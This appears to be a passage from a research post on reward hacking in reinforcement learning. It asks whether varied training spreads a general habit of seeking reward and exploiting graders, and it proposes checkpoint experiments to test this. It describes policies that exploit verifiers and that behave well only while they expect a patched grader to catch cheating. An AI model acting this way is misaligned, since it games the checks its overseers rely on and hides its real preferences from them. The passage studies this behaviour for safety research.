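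Reward-seeking could speed up or delay the next exploit after a patch. A policy that looks for the grading program may find a new flaw sooner. But if it predicts that the patched verifier will catch cheating, it may do the task as intended for as long as that seems likely to earn more reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only a model's beliefs about the grader, not its underlying preferences. If no exploits appear in a patched environment, researchers should therefore also test the policy in another environment with a weaker verifier.

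### Why varied training might strengthen the habit

Companies train their models in many environments at once, and this variety may matter as much as the amount of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. After patching one environment, researchers could use the framework to check whether the unpatched ones in the training mix still encourage reward-seeking.

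*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to predict that varied training favours strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in one place. A simple count shows why. Suppose a run has 76,800 rollouts, and each environment has its own trick, which the policy tries in 1% of rollouts there. The policy also looks for whatever earns reward in 0.1% of all rollouts, and this habit works in every environment.

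| Number of environments | Times the policy tries each trick | Times the policy uses the general habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 77 |
| 10 | 77 | 77 |
| 100 | 8 | 77 |

With one environment, training has ten times as many opportunities to reinforce the trick as the habit, but with 100 environments it has ten times as many to reinforce the habit as any one trick. If the habit started at half the frequency, the opportunities would be equal at 20 environments instead of ten. Plotting this number of environments against the habit's starting frequency gives a straight line on logarithmic scales. The boundary in *Physics of RL* is also nearly straight, so even a very rare habit could come to dominate if training were varied enough.

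The argument holds only if what the policy learns in one environment carries over to the others. If looking for reward in a coding task didn't make the policy more likely to do so in an office task, the habit would have no advantage over the separate tricks. The count also leaves out honest problem-solving, which works in many environments too and competes with the habit.

If the prediction is right, patching one environment would remove only a small part of what sustains the habit, and the policy would bring the habit back to the patched environment each time it trained there. An experiment in a single environment could therefore make patches look more durable than they would be in a company's full training run.

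The prediction also means that the effect of extra compute could depend on how it is used. Khatri and colleagues used it to make more passes over the same set of mathematics problems, which gives a policy more chances to find the exploits in those problems but adds no new environments. Using the same compute on new kinds of tasks should favour a general habit more.

### Comparing early and late checkpoints

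Researchers could separate the three explanations by patching an environment and starting new runs from an early and a late checkpoint of the same original run. Every new run would use the same patched verifier and training budget. They would then compare how long each group took to reach onset.

| If longer training mainly brings | Expected result after the patch |
|---|---|
| More chances | Both groups take about equally long to reach onset. |
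| Stronger versions of old exploits | The late group is faster, but only at variants of the old exploit. |
| A habit of seeking reward | The late group is also faster at unrelated kinds of exploit. |

The late checkpoint is better at the task and gives less varied answers, which could hide a habit of exploiting. Researchers can control for the difference in skill by choosing problems so that each group starts with a similar success rate.

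The comparison also needs the usual control, a policy trained for equally long against a secure verifier. If this policy and the late checkpoint both find unrelated exploits faster than the early checkpoint does, ordinary reinforcement learning may be enough to produce the habit.

If the late group's hazard were twice the early group's, the experiment would need about 65 onsets in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At hazards of 1% and 2% per ten steps, that would require about 57 runs of 600 steps from each checkpoint. With a model as small as Lyu and colleagues', the runs would take at most about 1,100 processor-hours.

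Researchers could also measure the grader gap at both checkpoints before retraining. If the late checkpoint had a much larger gap but took just as long to find an unrelated exploit, training would have increased reward-seeking without making discovery faster.
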